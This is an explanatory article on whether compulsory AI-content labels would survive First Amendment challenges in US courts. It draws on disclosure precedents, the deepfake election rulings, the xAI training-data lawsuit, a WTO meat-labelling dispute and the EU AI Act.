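American courts will probably uphold a rule requiring a short AI notice on advertisements, but they would probably strike down one requiring a notice on news articles, novels or political jokes. The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops governments from forcing people to speak as well as from silencing them, and a mandatory label is forced speech. It binds only governments, so TikTok and Kickstarter can require AI labels from their users without violating it.

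### A lenient test and two stricter ones

In the 1980s, Ohio lawyer Philip Zauderer advertised for clients injured by a contraceptive device and promised they would owe no legal fees if they lost. Ohio's rules required him to add that losing clients might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld this requirement in 1985 because a seller has only a minimal interest in withholding facts from an advertisement.

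Under the *Zauderer* test, a government can compel a disclosure in commercial speech (roughly, speech that proposes a sale) if the disclosure is purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a legitimate aim, and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive when courts apply this test, according to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026).

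If a commercial disclosure doesn't qualify, judges usually apply intermediate scrutiny. The government must then show that the label directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. If the speech isn't commercial, judges usually apply strict scrutiny, under which the law must serve a compelling interest in the least restrictive way. Few laws meet that standard. Newspapers make money, but their articles don't propose a sale, so a compulsory label on an article would probably face strict scrutiny.

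### Milk, meat and weedkiller

Vermont required shops to identify milk from cows treated with the growth hormone rBST. In *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Vermont, blocked the law by two votes to one. Vermont had defended the law by citing the public's right to know, without claiming that the milk was unsafe. The judges held that "consumer curiosity alone" could not justify compelling even an accurate statement, and that curious shoppers could buy from dairies that disclosed voluntarily. Judge Pierre Leval dissented, arguing that Vermonters had serious reasons for wanting the label, including the health of cows and the survival of small farms.

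*American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014) reached the opposite result. The Department of Agriculture required shops to state where the animals behind their meat were born, raised and slaughtered. The full federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule and held that the *Zauderer* test isn't limited to preventing deception. It cited the long history of origin labels, shoppers' interest in them and their possible use during a food poisoning outbreak. Nobody disputed the facts on the label. The judges accepted that "slaughtered" might carry an innuendo, but the rule let shops write "harvested" instead.

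The two rulings don't settle what counts as more than curiosity. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge and now on the Supreme Court, agreed with the meat ruling but wrote that a government can't justify a label just by saying it wants to inform consumers, since every disclosure rule informs consumers. He relied instead on the tradition of supporting American producers, and AI labels have no such tradition behind them.

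The third case concerned a warning about glyphosate, a weedkiller. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified it as probably carcinogenic, but the US Environmental Protection Agency disagreed. California's Proposition 65 required a warning that glyphosate was "known" to the state to cause cancer. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, ruled against the warning. "Known" was accurate under the state's legal definition, but an ordinary shopper would think scientists had settled the question. California proposed a longer warning that mentioned the disagreement, and the court rejected that too.

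### Where the lenient test stops

Companies now cite *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), an abortion case, against all kinds of labels. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them run by opponents of abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply the *Zauderer* test because the notice described the state's services, not the centres' own, and because abortion is anything but "uncontroversial".

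Unlicensed centres had to disclose that they were unlicensed. That notice failed too, even though it stated a plain fact about the centres themselves. California had shown little need for it, and a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to carry 29 more words from the government, in up to 13 languages. The Court added that it was not questioning long-accepted health warnings or factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

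A two-letter "AI" label avoids the second problem almost entirely. The first problem matters more for platforms, because a platform that must label a user's video is describing somebody else's work, not its own service. The Second Circuit made a similar distinction in August 2026, when it struck down a New York City law that made delivery apps give restaurants their customers' details. The law required the apps to disclose information about customers, not just about their own services, according to Reuters' *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps’ data unconstitutional* (2026).

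### Is "AI-generated" a plain fact?

The closest American precedent for an AI label is a New York law requiring shops that use a customer's personal data to set a price to state, "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." Retailers argued that the notice makes an ordinary practice sound dangerous. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed their case in October 2025, in an opinion that The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* (2025) quotes at length. He reasoned that the notice is necessarily accurate because the law applies only when an algorithm has used personal data to set the price. He considered the retailers' predictions about how customers would react speculative, and he said the shops' use of algorithms is undisputed even if the public disagrees about algorithms themselves.

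The same reasoning would support an AI label. People disagree about whether AI writing is any good, but a publisher doesn't take a side by printing "AI wrote this", and it is still free to add that its AI articles are excellent.

The retailers have appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group that supports them, calls the notice "ominous" and points out that the algorithm may only be offering a discount on something a shopper left in an online basket. An AI company could make the same complaint with better evidence, since experiments have found that readers judge the same article to be less accurate when it has an AI label.

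In February 2026, a federal judge blocked a Texas warning on food containing certain ingredients, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *American Beverage Association v. Paxton* (2026). The warning attributed its disapproval to regulators in four foreign jurisdictions without naming the ingredient or the reason, and most of the ingredients are legal in the United States. In a later brief in the case, the Washington Legal Foundation argued that any message the government requires is controversial if it discourages people from buying the product. Taken literally, this argument would also endanger cigarette warnings, so courts are unlikely to accept it in full. But Sokhansanj and Arnold see a similar pattern in recent rulings, in which judges are more suspicious of labels that suggest harm than of those that explain how a product works.

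The label "AI-generated" describes how something was made, but many readers take it to suggest harm. It would probably still survive a challenge under Judge Rakoff's approach, because he looked for a specific word whose ordinary meaning made the statement false, such as "known" in the weedkiller notice, rather than judging the notice's overall impression.

Under that approach, requiring the label "AI-generated" on work made partly by people would still be open to legal challenge, because readers often assume the phrase means AI did everything. If a journalist researched and wrote a report and AI then rewrote the prose, the label might meet the legal definition and still mislead an ordinary reader. "Rewritten with AI" would be safer in court and more informative.

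### The lawsuit over training data

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging the California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Its outcome could decide which test applies to AI labels in the western states. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He found that the summaries were commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). But he applied intermediate scrutiny, noting that the Supreme Court has rarely used the *Zauderer* test outside misleading advertising, and he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

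xAI has appealed and wants the Ninth Circuit to apply strict scrutiny, which could threaten nearly any disclosure law, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026), a privacy group on California's side, compares the summaries to ingredient lists and country-of-origin labels. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* also supports California on this point, although the institute exists to defend free speech. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at another group that supports California in the case, expects the courts to side with the state, according to Transformer.

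If intermediate scrutiny becomes the rule, a state will need evidence that its AI label achieves its aim, and each of the usual aims has a weakness. If the aim is to inform readers, opponents can argue that the label only satisfies curiosity, as the dairies did in Vermont. Fighting misinformation is a weightier aim, but in one experiment on social media posts, AI labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. A narrower aim, such as correcting a specific mistaken belief, is easier to defend. For example, viewers of a shampoo advertisement may believe that a real person is using the shampoo, and a notice that the performer is synthetic corrects that belief.

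### Election deepfakes

California and Hawaii banned certain deceptive election media but let people avoid the ban by adding a disclaimer. Courts have blocked both laws. Christopher Kohls brought the California case after he used an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice in a parody of her campaign advertisement.

In *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that the state has a compelling interest in honest elections. Judge John Mendez mentioned the robocalls before New Hampshire's 2024 primary that allegedly used Joe Biden's voice to tell people not to vote. But he found that California had not tried less restrictive methods, such as fact-checking, public education or a law limited to false statements about when and where to vote. The law also let almost anyone who received a banned video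 sue over it, even if it had not harmed them.

The law exempted satire only if it carried a disclaimer, and on many videos that disclaimer would have filled the whole screen. "Put simply, a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke," Mendez wrote. California offered to drop the rule on letter size, but Mendez replied that the law would then still require labels on satire but not on fakes meant to deceive voters. The order protects only Kohls and the other named plaintiffs.

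Earlier that month, Mendez had also struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which would have required platforms to remove political deepfakes that users reported (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). He found that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what users post, so he didn't rule on the free speech arguments (Particle.news, *Federal Judge Strikes Down California's Election Deepfake Ban*). A state law requiring platforms to label users' AI content could face the same objection.

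In January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) permanently blocked the state's law, three days before it was due to apply to that year's elections. One plaintiff, Dawn O'Brien, wanted to post an AI image of Hawaii's governor holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". The law would have required a disclaimer in letters as large as the largest text in the image, which would have competed with the sign. Hawaii's expert agreed that better media literacy would help people spot deepfakes, but said that teaching it would cost more than a ban. The judge replied that the First Amendment doesn't let a state sacrifice speech for efficiency.

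These rulings leave open whether a milder law would be constitutional. Both states punished unlabelled content, Hawaii with criminal penalties, and both used vague standards such as a risk of harming a candidate's prospects. In 2010, the Supreme Court applied a test that is easier for the government to meet than strict scrutiny and upheld rules requiring political advertisements to name who paid for them. Mendez rejected the comparison between those rules and AI labels on satire. A higher court might accept it for a small AI notice on advertisements that candidates pay for.

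### The meat label that lost at the World Trade Organization

The meat label that a Washington court upheld in 2014 lost at the World Trade Organization (WTO) a year later. Canada and Mexico complained that it discriminated against their cattle, even though American and foreign meat both needed labels. To label meat accurately, a slaughterhouse had to separate cattle by where they were born and raised. Suppose this costs a plant $100,000 a year and 2,000 of its cattle are Canadian. If it buys only American cattle, it saves $50 for each Canadian animal it replaces.

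The WTO's appeal judges agreed in 2012 that telling shoppers where meat comes from is a legitimate aim. But they faulted the American rules for making farmers and slaughterhouses record far more than shoppers saw, partly because restaurants and many processed foods were exempt. The United States responded in 2013 by requiring more detailed labels, which the WTO found even more burdensome for imports. In December 2015, the WTO authorised Canada and Mexico to impose retaliatory tariffs on about $1 billion of trade a year, and Congress repealed the requirement for beef and pork within two weeks.

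An AI rule could fail in the same way if it looked neutral but made foreign systems more expensive to use, for example by accepting only a watermark that domestic companies already had. The risk is probably small, because the agreement in the meat case covers goods, and much AI content crosses borders as a digital service under different rules. The WTO's appeal body also stopped functioning in December 2019, so a country that loses a case can often stall it by appealing.

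### How the EU weighs the same interests

Under European law, a mandatory label must be proportionate, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim without burdening other rights more than necessary. It does not have to be uncontroversial. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that food from Israeli settlements in occupied territory must be labelled as such, partly because shoppers may have ethical reasons to care about its origin. Few facts on a food label are more politically contested, and an American judge might well have dismissed the shoppers' interest as mere curiosity.

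The EU has room to require labels on unreviewed AI news, which an American state could hardly do. But the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects expression and the arts, and the AI Act takes account of both. The Act exempts text that an editor has checked, and it says the disclosure on a satirical deepfake must not spoil people's enjoyment of the work. A small notice in the credits could satisfy the EU rule, whereas Hawaii would have required large letters throughout the video. Article 50 is too new for the Court of Justice to have ruled on it, but a publisher fined under it could ask a national court to refer the question there.

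### Which AI labels look safest?

The table shows how American courts would probably treat different AI labels. None of the rulings above concerns a compulsory AI label on ordinary commercial content, so the first three rows are predictions based on related cases.

| Compulsory label | Likely test | Main weakness | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short notice of a synthetic performer in an advertisement | *Zauderer* | The appeals over price notices and training data could narrow the test | Low |
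| "AI-written" on a shop's listing for a book | *Zauderer* or intermediate | Opponents can call the interest curiosity | Low to moderate |
| Hidden mark that the AI provider adds | Unsettled | The mark also goes into users' own political and artistic work | Moderate |
| "May mislead" on all AI content in advertisements | Intermediate | It is a judgement, and often a false one | High |
| Notice on news articles or inside novels | Strict | The speech isn't commercial | High |
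| Platform's label on users' posts | Probably strict | Section 230, and the platform must describe other people's work | High |
| Large disclaimer on political satire | Strict | Courts have already rejected two | Very high |

Where a notice appears can matter as much as what it says. "AI-written" beside the price on a bookshop's web page is a fact about a product, because the page proposes a sale, but the same words on the first page of the novel would alter a work of art. The EU's text rule would be especially vulnerable to a legal challenge if an American state copied it, because it applies to text on matters of public interest, which the First Amendment protects most strongly.

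The hidden mark required by California's AI Transparency Act doesn't interrupt a joke, which is a point in the law's favour. A satirist might still object to a mark that helps others find and remove the work, and the objection would be stronger if the mark identified the user.

Even when a state can't force a publisher to label a machine-written novel, it can punish the publisher for selling the novel as "human-written", because the First Amendment doesn't protect false or misleading advertising. The publisher could avoid that risk by saying nothing, but readers who care could then look for books labelled "human-written", much as the judges in the milk case told shoppers to do.
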